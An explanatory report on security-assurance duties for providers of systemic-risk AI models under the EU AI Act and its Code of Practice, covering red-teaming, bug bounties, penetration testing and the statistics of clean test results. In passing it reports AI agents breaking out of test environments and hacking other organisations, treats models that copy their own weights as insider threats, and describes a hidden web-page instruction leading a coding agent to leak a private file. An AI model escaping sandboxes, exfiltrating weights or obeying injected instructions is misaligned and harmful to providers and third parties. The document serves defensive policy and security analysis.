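# Security testing and assurance duties for providers of AI models with systemic risk in the EU

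## The legal duty to secure a model and the meaning of assurance

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires the companies behind the most capable AI models ("providers" in the Act) to protect those models against theft and intrusion. Security assurance means checking whether that protection works. It involves hiring attackers to try to break in, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, commissioning reviews by independent experts, and reporting to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

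The file that most needs protecting contains the model's parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies this file can run the model on other hardware, where the developer cannot monitor it, limit its use or recall the copy. They can also retrain the copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

### Which models pose systemic risk

The security duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Commission summarises the legal definition of systemic risk as large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact.

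Nobody can determine that before a model's release, so the Act presumes that a model belongs to the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples, all since superseded. The threshold is not very high by current standards. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would pass it in under twelve days.

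Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act, shows that the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk based on factors besides compute, such as its training data, number of users, autonomy and access to tools. The provider can then ask the Commission to reconsider, giving reasons.

The number of companies covered affects what the rules can reasonably demand of them. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reprints a statement by the independent experts, including Zacherl, who led the drafting of the EU's security guidance for these models. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to update it or let providers contest the presumption quickly. Security measures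 drafted for a few very rich companies may be a poor fit if the rules cover many more providers.

### What Article 55(1)(d) requires

*Article 55* places four extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and, under paragraph 1, point (d), "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, including servers and data centres. The cybersecurity duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or inside a product, according to *Recital 114*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles in the European Commission's edition of the Act.

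The duty to secure a model is separate from the first duty on the list, model evaluation, which includes "adversarial testing". That term refers to model red-teaming, in which people try to make the model say or do something harmful. Red-teaming of this kind does not test the company's own defences, so a model could refuse every dangerous request even if its weights were stored on a poorly secured server.

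Point (d) is a single clause, and its meaning depends almost entirely on the word "adequate". It does not specify which attackers the protection must withstand or how the protection should be tested. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended many other parts of the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) but left this article unchanged. A provider must therefore look outside the Act to learn what adequate security is and how to prove that it has it.

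### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

European standards bodies would normally supply the detail. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, describes that route as far too slow for these rules because such standards can take years to write. The Code itself took eleven months and fills the gap in the meantime. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and its Safety and Security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

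The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board of member state representatives have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and providers who sign it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty.

Under Article 55, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested in support of a law, and meeting one brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will take the provider to be complying with the Act. CSET wrote that adherence to the Code also brings a "presumption of conformity", but Article 55 gives codes of practice a weaker status. According to the Code's own statement of objectives, adherence "does not constitute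 conclusive evidence of compliance". A Signatory (a provider that has signed the Code) that carries out every measure therefore has a good case, but the Commission could still find its security inadequate.

The Commission lists 21 Signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter probably has no effect yet on many of the smaller companies on the list, because it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

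Meta, notably, declined to sign. In a post on 18 July 2025 that Mondaq quotes, its executive Joel Kaplan announced the decision and wrote that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI." Meta still competes at the frontier. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported in October that the company had released Muse Wonder and claimed that it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work, though it published no benchmarks.

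A provider that refuses to sign the Code still has the full legal duty, and must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's *General FAQ* says it expects the provider to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory can choose its own methods but must justify each one.

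The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement has barely started. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information, after AI agents at both companies broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Formal proceedings may follow within weeks. Until a case ends in a decision, the Code is the best available guide to what "adequate" means.

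### Commitment 6 and the Security Goal

Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter makes the Act's one clause specific enough for a security team to apply. Signatories undertake to protect their models and physical infrastructure throughout the model lifecycle, including before release, so that the risks of unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft stay at an acceptable level. The commitment does not cover a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, and it ends once the provider publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them.

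That second limit makes a company's release plans relevant. When Constantin wrote, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights of Muse Wonder. If it does, the weights will no longer be a secret to protect. But both limits come from the Code, and Article 55(1)(d) contains neither, so a non-signatory that relied on them would have to persuade the Commission that the Act allows it.

Under Measure 6.1, each Signatory writes a Security Goal that specifies the attackers its security mitigations are meant to withstand. A security mitigation is any measure against the three dangers above. The Signatory must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities, since more capable models are more attractive to steal. The Goal must cover at least "non-state external threats", "insider threats" and "other expected threat actors", because the Code's glossary defines "including", the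 word that introduces this list, as marking a minimum.

The glossary is unusually concrete about the outside attacker. A non-state external threat is a hostile operation by non-state actors with these features:

- It is roughly comparable to the work of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals.
- It lasts several months, on a total budget of up to EUR 1 million for that one operation.
- The attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no existing access to the target.

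This describes a well-organised criminal group, much more capable than a lone hacker but much less capable than a large intelligence service. A provider that expects a state to target its weights has to include that state under "other expected threat actors". Because the Code has no comparable description of a state attacker, two providers could both mention states and mean very different things.

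The yardstick also measures attacks by human labour, which has quickly become outdated. Some of an attacker's work no longer needs people. One of the incidents Stanciuc described was a break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. EUR 1 million therefore probably buys a stronger attack at the end of 2026 than it did when the drafters chose the figure. The wording can cover such attacks, because it concerns operations comparable to the work of ten professionals, however many people take part. A provider that read it as a headcount would prepare for too weak an attacker.

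The definition of insiders is also broad. It covers disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who get themselves hired, and AI models. A model that copies its own weights out of secure storage counts as an insider threat, as does an accidental leak.

Measure 6.2 requires Signatories to implement mitigations that meet the Goal, including those in the Code's Appendix 4. Each entry in the appendix gives a mitigation objective and a way to achieve it. Signatories may use a different method if it achieves the same objective, and they may phase in the mitigations as a model becomes more capable.

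Because the provider writes its own Goal, its security is adequate only if the Goal names the right attackers and the mitigations stop them. A provider could have excellent evidence that its mitigations meet the Goal and still fall short of the Act because the Goal was not demanding enough. The tests and reviews in the Code mostly address whether the mitigations stop the named attackers.

### What assurance consists of

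Signatories also commit to "obtain assurance that their security mitigations meet the Security Goal", by means of a list of tests, reviews and monitoring measures. The glossary has no entry for "assurance". The word has a fairly stable sense in auditing and engineering, where it means justified confidence that something is as its owner describes it. It has five parts:

1. A claim, which is the statement that someone is supposed to believe. Here it is that the provider's mitigations meet its Security Goal.
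2. Criteria for judging the claim. The Goal supplies the attackers, and the mitigation objectives supply the results to look for, such as preventing unauthorised access to stored weights.
3. Evidence, for example test results, access logs, system settings and interviews with staff.
4. An assessor, who weighs the evidence against the criteria and reaches a conclusion. This may be an employee, an internal audit department or an outside firm.
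5. A degree of confidence in the conclusion, which depends on how much the assessor saw, how hard anyone tried to prove the claim wrong, and how long ago.

The Code specifies the claim and many of the criteria, but it barely addresses confidence. Its closest provision requires Signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, in case someone circumvents or disables their mitigations. The rule sets no figure or grade, so one provider may call a model "assured" on far less evidence than another would.

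Assurance is different from the control it concerns, which is the protective measure itself. For example, in the text that Zacherl reproduces, Signatories are to encrypt stored weights to at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to hold secrets. This control is very strong in theory, because a 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for any attacker to guess.

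A company that encrypts its model's weights still has to decrypt them whenever it runs the model, so some servers, programs and staff accounts can use the key. An attacker who takes over one of those accounts may get the weights without breaking the encryption. Encryption is the control, and assurance means showing that only the few people and programs that need the keys can reach them. An assessor would list every account and program able to use a key, compare that list with those that need access, try to obtain a key through an account that should not have one, and check whether the attempt set off an alarm.

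Even then, the conclusion should state the limits of the result. Suppose a team with an ordinary engineer's access spends six weeks trying to get the keys and fails. That is reasonably good evidence that a rogue engineer working alone couldn't get them, but weaker evidence that ten professionals with several months and EUR 1 million couldn't. If the company rebuilds its key system the following week, most of this evidence no longer applies.

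## What the Code's security assurance clause requires

Appendix 4.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) covers security assurance in about 200 words. It lists seven objectives and a method for each.

| Item | Objective | Listed method |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Independent confirmation that the mitigations work, if the provider's own expertise is inadequate | Regular independent external security reviews, as appropriate |
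| Red-teaming | Checking network and physical access controls, and finding gaps | Frequent red-teaming, as appropriate |
| Bug bounty | Checking the integrity of network software | Competitive bounty programmes that encourage the public to test public-facing endpoints, as appropriate |
| Integrity testing | Checking the protections against insiders | Periodic personnel integrity testing |
| Reporting channel | Making it easier to report security issues | Secure channels for third parties |
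| Detection | Noticing suspicious or malicious activity | Monitoring tools on all networks and devices |
| Response | Reacting to malicious activity quickly and effectively | A security team that watches alerts and handles incidents |

Only the top four are tests, in which somebody examines or attacks the provider's defences and so produces evidence of how good they are. Reporting channels, detection tools and a response team are part of the defences. "Assurance" is a loose term for them, although they do produce some evidence, such as a log of the attacks that the team noticed. A provider that had all three but had never tested its defences would know very little about whether a capable thief could get its weights.

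### What the four tests cover

An outside security review is an examination by someone independent of the provider. The objective of having outside reviews applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and a provider may decide that its own expertise is adequate. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, omitted this condition from its summary of the Code, so readers could easily conclude that every Signatory must commission outside reviews.

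The red-teaming item does not specify the kind of red-teaming, but its objective concerns access to networks and buildings, which rules out model red-teaming. Testers would, for example, log in with a stolen password or follow an employee into a data centre.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find and report security flaws. Under the Code, it covers "public-facing endpoints", the points where outsiders' software can connect to the company's, such as the interface through which customers send prompts. The objective concerns network software in general, including the internal programs that move weights between servers. A bounty on public endpoints does not cover those programs.

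The Code does not define "personnel integrity testing". In police forces, an integrity test is a staged opportunity to break the rules. For example, someone might hand in a wallet full of cash to see whether the officer records all of it. An AI company could similarly have someone pose as a colleague and ask an engineer for an unapproved copy of the model's weights. But a provider could also read the phrase as meaning repeating background checks every few years, which would be cheaper and reveal much less.

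A bigger problem with this item is that it covers only tests of people. The Code counts AI models as possible insiders, and its protections against insiders include sandboxes, the isolated environments that are supposed to confine a model. Testing employees cannot show whether a sandbox can contain a model, and AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken out of test environments. The stated objective is to validate the insider protections in general, and under one of the Code's recitals, Signatories are to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A provider should therefore test its sandboxes as well, even though the listed method covers only staff.

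### The three items that operate security

A reporting channel can be as simple as a published address and an encryption key that let outsiders report flaws to the company privately.

For detection, the Code lets a provider install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, an intrusion detection system (IDS), or both. EDR software runs on each laptop or server and records what programs do there, while an IDS typically monitors network traffic for signs of an attack. But the response item calls for the security team to monitor EDR alerts, which a provider with only an IDS would not have. This looks like a drafting error, and the sensible reading is that the team should monitor whatever alerts its tools produce.

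None of the four testing objectives specifically mentions detection or response. Red-teaming is the natural way to test both, because one of its purposes is "security gap identification", and a team that copies a file and leaves unnoticed has found a gap in the monitoring. But a provider could define the exercise so narrowly that it tests neither.

The Code is also strictest about the operating items, which provide the least evidence of whether security works. It requires monitoring tools on "all networks and devices", but requires outside reviews, red-teaming and bounties only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

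### Replacing a listed method

Under Measure 6.2, a Signatory may deviate from any of the methods marked "(a)" in the appendix if it implements an alternative that achieves the same objective. The measure gives the Signatory's organisation and digital infrastructure as examples of reasons to deviate. The Signatory does not need permission first, but later justifies the change in its Model Report, the document on a model's risks and mitigations that it gives the AI Office.

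A recital goes further and encourages providers to substitute other methods. If a provider can show equal or better security by more efficient means, Samwald and colleagues want others to recognise this as an advance in the state of the art. This makes sense because the field changes so quickly that a fixed list of methods could be out of date within a year.

The rule works better in the rest of Appendix 4 than it does for assurance. Most objectives elsewhere describe a result, such as preventing unauthorised access to stored weights. If a provider replaces encryption with another measure and a thief can read the weights, the replacement has failed. The testing objectives in Appendix 4.5 mostly describe an activity, "validation", and almost any test validates something. A provider could replace a demanding test with a weak one and still say that it had validated its network software.

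The opening words of the appendix help close this gap by requiring assurance that the mitigations "meet the Security Goal". A substitute test therefore has to produce evidence about the attackers the provider named in that Goal. For example, a scan for out-of-date software would reveal little about what ten professionals could do in several months.

### A private bounty programme as a substitute

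Suppose a provider replaces its public bounty programme with a private one for 40 invited researchers, who sign confidentiality agreements. The listed method is a programme "to encourage public participation". The private programme excludes the public, so it deviates from that method, and the provider has to show that it achieves the objective.

That objective, "validation of network software integrity", does not mention the public. Forty skilled researchers could well achieve it, and might even do better than a crowd, because the provider can give them source code and access to internal systems that it would never give strangers.

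A major advantage of a public programme is that the provider doesn't choose who takes part. The one person who understands an obscure component may be someone nobody would have thought to invite. A company that picks its own testers may also gradually come to favour people it finds easy to work with, even without any bad intent.

The private programme probably meets the objective if it covers at least the same endpoints, pays well and keeps bringing in new people. Inviting five researchers to look at one product for two weeks is probably not enough. In either case, the provider needs a secure channel for uninvited outsiders to report flaws, because that is a separate item with its own objective.

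A provider that considers a public bounty inappropriate to its risks should still justify to the AI Office whatever it does instead. It could argue that it owes no justification because the words "as appropriate" mean it has not deviated from anything. This argument is weak because those words qualify the method, not the objective. The provider must still validate its network software somehow, and any method it uses in place of a public bounty is an alternative.

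### How often, and how much, is "appropriate"

The glossary does not define "regular", "frequent" or "periodic". In ordinary English, "regular" and "periodic" only mean that something recurs at intervals, so a review every three years could qualify. "Frequent" must mean more often than that, but the Code gives no way to tell whether once a year is enough.

Appendix 4.5 sets no figures comparable to those elsewhere in the Code. Appendix 4.3 requires a provider to check who has authorised access to the weights "on a regular basis of at least every six months". For model evaluations, Appendix 3 treats 20 business days as an appropriate period in most cases and suggests qualifications for the evaluators, such as three years' work in a relevant field. Under Appendix 4.5, a two-day exercise by junior staff counts as red-teaming unless the word "appropriate" rules it out.

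The glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether the provider uses best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. "As appropriate" is therefore stricter than it sounds. If red-teaming every quarter is necessary to keep the risk of theft acceptable, a provider that does it once a year breaks its commitment, however expensive the extra exercises would have been. But a provider can do less where less is necessary, so a company whose model barely exceeds the compute threshold and interests few thieves can reasonably test less often than one at the frontier.

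What counts as necessary is still a matter of judgement, and here the two related definitions come in:

- Best practice is whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves as the best methods at a given time.
- The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", and it goes beyond best practice.

The companies subject to the rules, of which there may be only a dozen or so, thus set the lower standard themselves. If they all ran one red-team exercise a year and considered that the best approach, a provider could argue that "frequent" means annual. They have much less control over the state of the art, because its definition isn't limited to AI companies, and a bank or defence contractor that tests its systems harder could be at the forefront.

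One recital supports the higher standard, stating that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. No security test can conclusively rule out theft, so on this reading most providers should be testing at the state of the art. However, "often" leaves some room for argument, and a recital guides interpretation without creating a separate commitment.

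The phrase "frequent red-teaming as appropriate" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the risks determine how often a provider must red-team, or whether it must do so at all. The first reading is better, because the objective of checking access controls is unconditional and a provider cannot achieve it by doing nothing.

### The absence of penetration testing

Appendix 4 never mentions penetration testing, which is strange because it is one of the most common ways to test a company's defences. In a penetration test, the company authorises people to try to break into specified systems within an agreed scope and time. Security red-teaming is more open-ended. The team imitates a real attacker pursuing an objective, such as copying a model's weights, and the exercise also shows whether anyone notices and responds.

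The Code does not require a Signatory to carry out a penetration test by name, and a Signatory cannot simply relabel its penetration test reports as red-teaming. It could offer them as a substitute under Measure 6.2, but they would probably achieve only part of the objective. Penetration tests identify security gaps in the systems that the testers were allowed to attack, and they do not check physical access unless the agreed scope included the buildings.

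Penetration tests may still be required despite the omission. Under Measure 6.2, the methods in Appendix 4 (or adequate substitutes) are a minimum. If a provider cannot show that its mitigations meet the Security Goal without a close technical test of a particular system, such as the servers that hold its encryption keys, it needs that test regardless of how the appendix labels it.

### How the wording changed between drafts

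The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November 2024, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Its only mention of security assurance was that security mitigations "could entail" assurance through "ongoing security red-teaming and accredited security reviews". The drafters asked readers which cybersecurity standards should apply.

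The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, listed seven measures that Signatories would commit to implementing. The drafters explained that readers had asked for more concrete mitigations. They set numerical targets for some other security measures, such as protecting 100% of the copies of unreleased weights, but none for assurance.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, reduced the list to "illustrative examples" joined by "or", so a Signatory could in principle have skipped red-teaming altogether. The drafters said that feedback about "the prescriptiveness of security measures", the opposite of the previous round's complaint, had led them to an "outcome-based approach". The outcome they chose was at least SL3, the third of five security levels defined by RAND,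 an American research organisation.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force of the list | "could entail" | "will include" | "illustrative examples" | Binding objectives, replaceable methods |
| Outside review | "accredited" | "frequent", by "an accredited third party" | "regular", by "an independent external party", "as necessary" | "regular", "as appropriate", "if internal expertise is inadequate" |
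| Red-teaming | "ongoing" | "frequent active" | "frequent", "as necessary" | "frequent", "as appropriate" |
| Bug bounty | Not mentioned | Open to the public | Open to the public, "as necessary" | Open to the public, for "public-facing endpoints", "as appropriate" |
| Security target | Proportionate to the risk | RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 | The provider's own Security Goal |

The final text is in some ways stronger than the March draft. The seven items bind Signatories again, and each now has a written objective that the AI Office can use to judge a substitute. The final text also adds personnel integrity testing. Changing "as necessary" to "as appropriate" strengthened it slightly, because the glossary's definition of "appropriate" still includes necessity and adds a link to best practice and the state of the art.

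Bug bounties stayed in the Code through every drafting round after December. HackerOne says in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* that it had asked the drafters to include them. The company runs bounty programmes for clients, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. Enterprise Security Tech quoted its chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, welcoming the fact that the final version retained "frequent active red-teaming". The word "active" had been dropped by March, though it is hard to see what difference that made. Limiting bounties to public-facing endpoints probably makes little difference either, since members of the public can rarely reach anything else lawfully.

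The losses that concern outside review matter more. Accreditation means that a recognised body has checked an assessor's competence. When the drafters replaced "accredited" with "independent", they added some protection against reviewers who are too friendly with the provider but removed the check on competence. The final draft then made the outside review conditional.

The December list also included public policies to protect security whistleblowers from retribution. The March draft removed these from the assurance clause. The final Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture, and in connection with information about systemic risks. This is a pity, because an engineer who knows that a server is badly protected can provide better evidence than a month of testing.

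The final clause also omits penetration testing, though this change is less visible. The December and March drafts tied the assurance measures to publications of NIST, the US standards agency. One of the passages they cited by section number, section 5.2 of Special Publication 800-115, is about penetration testing. The drafts referred to penetration testing only through that citation, which the drafters removed with the other NIST references.

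The drafters' joint statement on the final text, reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not link either to security assurance. It also urges the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on complying with the Code, which could define "frequent" numerically without a new round of negotiation.

The final Code no longer requires providers to reach any particular RAND level, so testers have no outside benchmark to measure a provider against unless the provider adopts one. Part of RAND SL3 remains, however. The December draft described SL3 as protection against well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, and every Security Goal must still cover both groups. The final Code also calls for providers to describe how far their mitigations align with standards or guidance such as RAND's.

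## What penetration tests, red-teaming and bug bounties can show

A security test can prove that defences are weak much more easily than it can prove that they are strong. If testers copy a model's weights, the provider knows that the weights can be copied. If they fail, the defences may be strong, but the testers may also have run out of time, attacked the wrong system or lacked skill. How much a failed attempt shows depends on what the testers could attack, where they started and how long they had.

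### Five kinds of security test

Companies vary these arrangements, but the typical ones look like this:

| Test | What it covers | Starting access | Usual length | Who knows about it | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Every machine the scanning program can reach | None, or an ordinary login | Hours, repeated weekly or even daily | The security team | The program recognised no known flaw |
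| Penetration test | An agreed list of systems | Anything from none to a staff account and the source code | Days to a few weeks | The security team and the systems' owners | These testers found no serious flaw in those systems in that time |
| Security red-teaming | The people, buildings and systems between an attacker and an objective | Usually none, with help later | Months | A handful of managers | The team did not reach the objective by the routes it tried |
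| Bug bounty | Systems the company has listed, mostly public ones | The same as any customer's | No end date | Everyone | Nobody has reported a flaw |
| Personnel integrity test | One employee's response to a staged request | A colleague's trust | Minutes to days | One or two managers | That employee resisted that request |

A vulnerability scan is the cheapest of these. A program checks each machine for known flaws, such as an old version of a web server with a published vulnerability. It can cover thousands of machines overnight, but it mostly finds flaws that somebody has already described, and it doesn't test whether an attacker could combine several small ones.

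A penetration tester combines separate weaknesses. For example, a password found on a forgotten test server might also open a database. But testers examine only the systems on an agreed list. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a manual for imitation attacks on banks, describes penetration tests as a detailed and useful check for technical flaws, often in a single system. These tests leave out the full course of an attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology. Testers might find nothing wrong with the server that stores a model's weights, yet miss that a thief could get a new password by ringing the help desk and pretending to be an engineer, because the help desk was not on the list.

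A security red team pursues an objective by almost any route the rules allow, including calling the help desk. This makes the exercise more realistic than a penetration test but less thorough, because a team that gets in with a stolen password on the second day has no reason to examine the other possible entrances. Red-teaming therefore doesn't replace penetration tests, and a provider protecting something as valuable as model weights needs both.

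A bug bounty that brings in no reports is hard to interpret. The software may be sound, few skilled people may have looked because the rewards were low, or someone may have found a flaw and sold it to a criminal. A provider can record how many people took part and roughly how long they spent, but it cannot count those who found a flaw and did not report it. Bounty rules also usually require participants to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw, so even a good report rarely shows whether an attacker could have gone on to reach the model's weights.

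Integrity tests cover only a sample of the staff. Suppose one engineer in twenty would send a colleague an unapproved copy of the weights. If managers test ten engineers at random, there is about a 60% chance that all ten will refuse. The provider may then conclude that its staff are reliable, even though a thief needs only one engineer to comply.

These tests also put less pressure on staff than a real attacker could. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), which covers tests of the significant banks that the ECB supervises, lists bribing, blackmailing and threatening employees among the actions that banks and their testers should agree to forbid. The ban is obviously right, but it means the tests can't show how staff would respond to a bribe of EUR 200,000, which the Code's outside attacker could afford.

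### Model red-teaming and jailbreak bounties

The Code covers model red-teaming in a different part, Appendix 3 on model evaluation. That appendix calls for checks on whether safety mitigations hold up against "jailbreaking", which means using a prompt to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

Model evaluation can create a security problem. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, providers must give evaluators adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations and a view of its internal workings. They must also take into account the resulting risk to the model's security. An outside evaluator's account is another way for attackers to reach the model, so a security red team should be free to attack that account.

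A jailbreak bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for prompts that defeat a model's refusals, provides evidence about safety mitigations, and a provider should not count it as security assurance. It closely resembles the bounty in the Code's assurance clause, since it is competitive, open to the public and aimed at a public-facing endpoint, but the clause's objective is to validate the integrity of network software. An ordinary jailbreak does not compromise the servers or steal the weights, and the person who carries it out is a customer with authorised access.

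Some reports to a jailbreak bounty do concern security, however. If the finder gained access to a file, an account or a machine, the failure is one of security, even if they only typed ordinary English, whereas obtaining a recipe for a poison exposes a safety failure. For example, a hidden instruction in a web page could get a company's internal coding agent to send a stranger a file from private storage. The model followed an instruction it should have ignored, but the agent also had permissions that let a stranger's instruction reach private files. Similarly, a malformed request might cause a server to skip its login check and connect a customer to an unreleased model, which is unauthorised access and covered by Commitment 6.

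If a model tries to copy its own weights, the attempt is evidence about the model's behaviour, and whether the sandbox stops it is evidence about security. A provider can run one bounty for both kinds of finding, provided it records them separately.

### A red-team exercise aimed at model weights

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) describes how to run a red-team exercise at a bank, and most of the steps carry over to an AI company. The Code does not include instructions for running a red-team exercise.

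In the first step, scoping, a small control team of senior staff plans the exercise and keeps it secret. The team chooses an objective, which the bank rules call a "flag". For an AI company, the obvious flag is getting a copy of the weights out of the company's network. The control team would be wise to plant a dummy file of the same size in the same storage, with the same protection, because testers who took the real weights would themselves cause a leak.

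A supplier can limit the scope of a test by refusing to take part. If the model weights are in another company's data centre and that company refuses, the testers cannot test its systems, and a clean result does not cover them.

The next step is threat intelligence, which means finding out who might attack the company and what they could learn about it. Researchers look for staff passwords on sale, web addresses that someone could mistake for the company's own, and posts in which employees mention internal software. This typically takes about four weeks in bank tests, according to the European Commission. The researchers then propose scenarios. An AI company's scenarios should cover every attacker in its Security Goal, such as a ten-person criminal group, a dishonest engineer, and an AI agent already running inside the network. An exercise that omits the dishonest engineer provides very little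 evidence about insiders.

The attempt has three parts, which the bank rules call "in, through, and out". The testers get into the network, move from system to system until they reach the flag, and leave with it. The last part is unusually difficult for weights because the file is large. Copying one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours, which gives the defenders a good chance to notice. The testers should try to move the dummy file out, rather than stop once they can read it, so that they also test the limits and alarms on outgoing traffic.

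The defenders, or "blue team", do not know about the exercise. If they did, they would probably be more alert than usual, and the result would make their defences look better than they are. The control team does know, so it can find out what the defenders notice and stop a false emergency from escalating, for instance before somebody calls the police.

Whether the defenders detected the testers can change what a result means. Suppose an alarm goes off on day 12, an analyst dismisses it, and the testers copy the dummy file on day 60. The monitoring tool worked but the response failed, so buying a better tool would waste money. Or suppose the testers fail because the defenders spot them and lock their accounts within an hour. That is much stronger evidence of good security than if the testers had simply run out of time.

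Afterwards, the testers write a report listing the routes that worked, the routes that didn't and any help they received. The defenders write their own report, matching each step against their logs. Under the bank rules, the two teams then replay the attack together within ten weeks of its end. They also try variations, including attacks the testers had no time for, in a joint session called "purple teaming".

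The last step is to repair the flaws and test again. Repeating the original attack shows only that this exact attack no longer works. If the testers got in with a password they found in a shared document, deleting the document closes that route but leaves the deeper fault, which is that a password alone opened the system. The bank rules require firms to analyse the root cause of each finding. In a good retest, the testers would therefore start with a different stolen password and see how far they get.

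### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a red team tries to copy the weights and fails. A simple calculation gives an idea of how reassured the provider should be. The numbers are invented, and the calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The testers and the attacker are equally skilled.
- Each person-month (one person's work for one month) brings the same chance of success, however much work came before it.
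- The defences are either weak or strong, and before the test the two are equally likely.
- Nothing changes between the test and the attack.

Testers break through weak defences at a rate of 0.1 per person-month, so a break-in takes ten person-months on average. For strong defences the rate is 0.002, which means an average of 500 person-months. If the rate is r and testers work for t person-months, the probability that they never break through is e^(−rt).

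The testers spend 3 person-months, such as three people working for one month. The attacker spends 40 person-months, such as ten people working for four months. That amount of effort is consistent with the outside attacker that every Security Goal must cover.

| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Testers find no way to the weights (3 person-months) | 74% | 99.4% |
| Attacker gets the weights (40 person-months) | 98% | 8% |

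A company with weak defences would therefore get a clean result 74% of the time, although the real attacker would almost certainly succeed. Strong defences produce a clean result 99.4% of the time, so one clean test lowers the probability that the defences are weak from 50% to 43% (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.994)). The attacker's overall chance of success falls only from 53% to 46%.

If the testers instead work for 40 person-months and still fail, the probability of weak defences drops to 2%. The attacker's chance of success falls to 9%, nearly all of which comes from the 8% chance of beating strong defences.

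Reducing the probability of weak defences to 5% takes about 30 person-months of testing that finds nothing. Ten exercises of 3 person-months each would be enough, but only if each team tried something new and the provider kept its systems unchanged throughout. A growing AI company is unlikely to keep its systems unchanged for that long.

Testers' success is far more informative than their failure. If they get the weights within 3 person-months, the probability that the defences are weak rises from 50% to 98%. A provider should be suspicious of a long record of clean results from short tests, because almost every provider gets clean results from such tests.

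The assumption of a constant chance could be wrong in either direction. Testers usually try the easiest routes first, so they may find more in their first month than in their tenth, and a short test would then be better than the calculation suggests. But some attacks need months of preparation before they have any chance of working. An attacker might get a job at the company, or break into a supplier and wait for it to send out an update. A short test can't include these attacks, which may well be the ones that matter most for model weights.

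A red team that fails to reach the weights may still find smaller flaws, and fixing them makes the provider safer. The calculation concerns only how far the provider can rely on the red team's failure as proof that the weights are secure.

### Starting inside the network

Testers can achieve more in a short test if they get some help. The ECB points out that real attackers may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, while testers have a deadline and must behave ethically. A bank can therefore tell its testers how its internal systems work. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, so they can move on to the next stage.

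Suppose that starting inside saves three quarters of the work, whether the defences are weak or strong. Three person-months of testing from inside then count for as much as twelve from outside. One clean test from inside lowers the probability of weak defences to 24%, compared with 43% for a clean test from outside with the same effort.

Such a test shows what an attacker can do once inside, but provides no evidence about the outer defences. It therefore overstates the risk from the Code's outside attacker, who starts with no access to the company, though it is realistic for insiders. A sensible programme would include some exercises that start from the open internet and others that start from an ordinary engineer's laptop.

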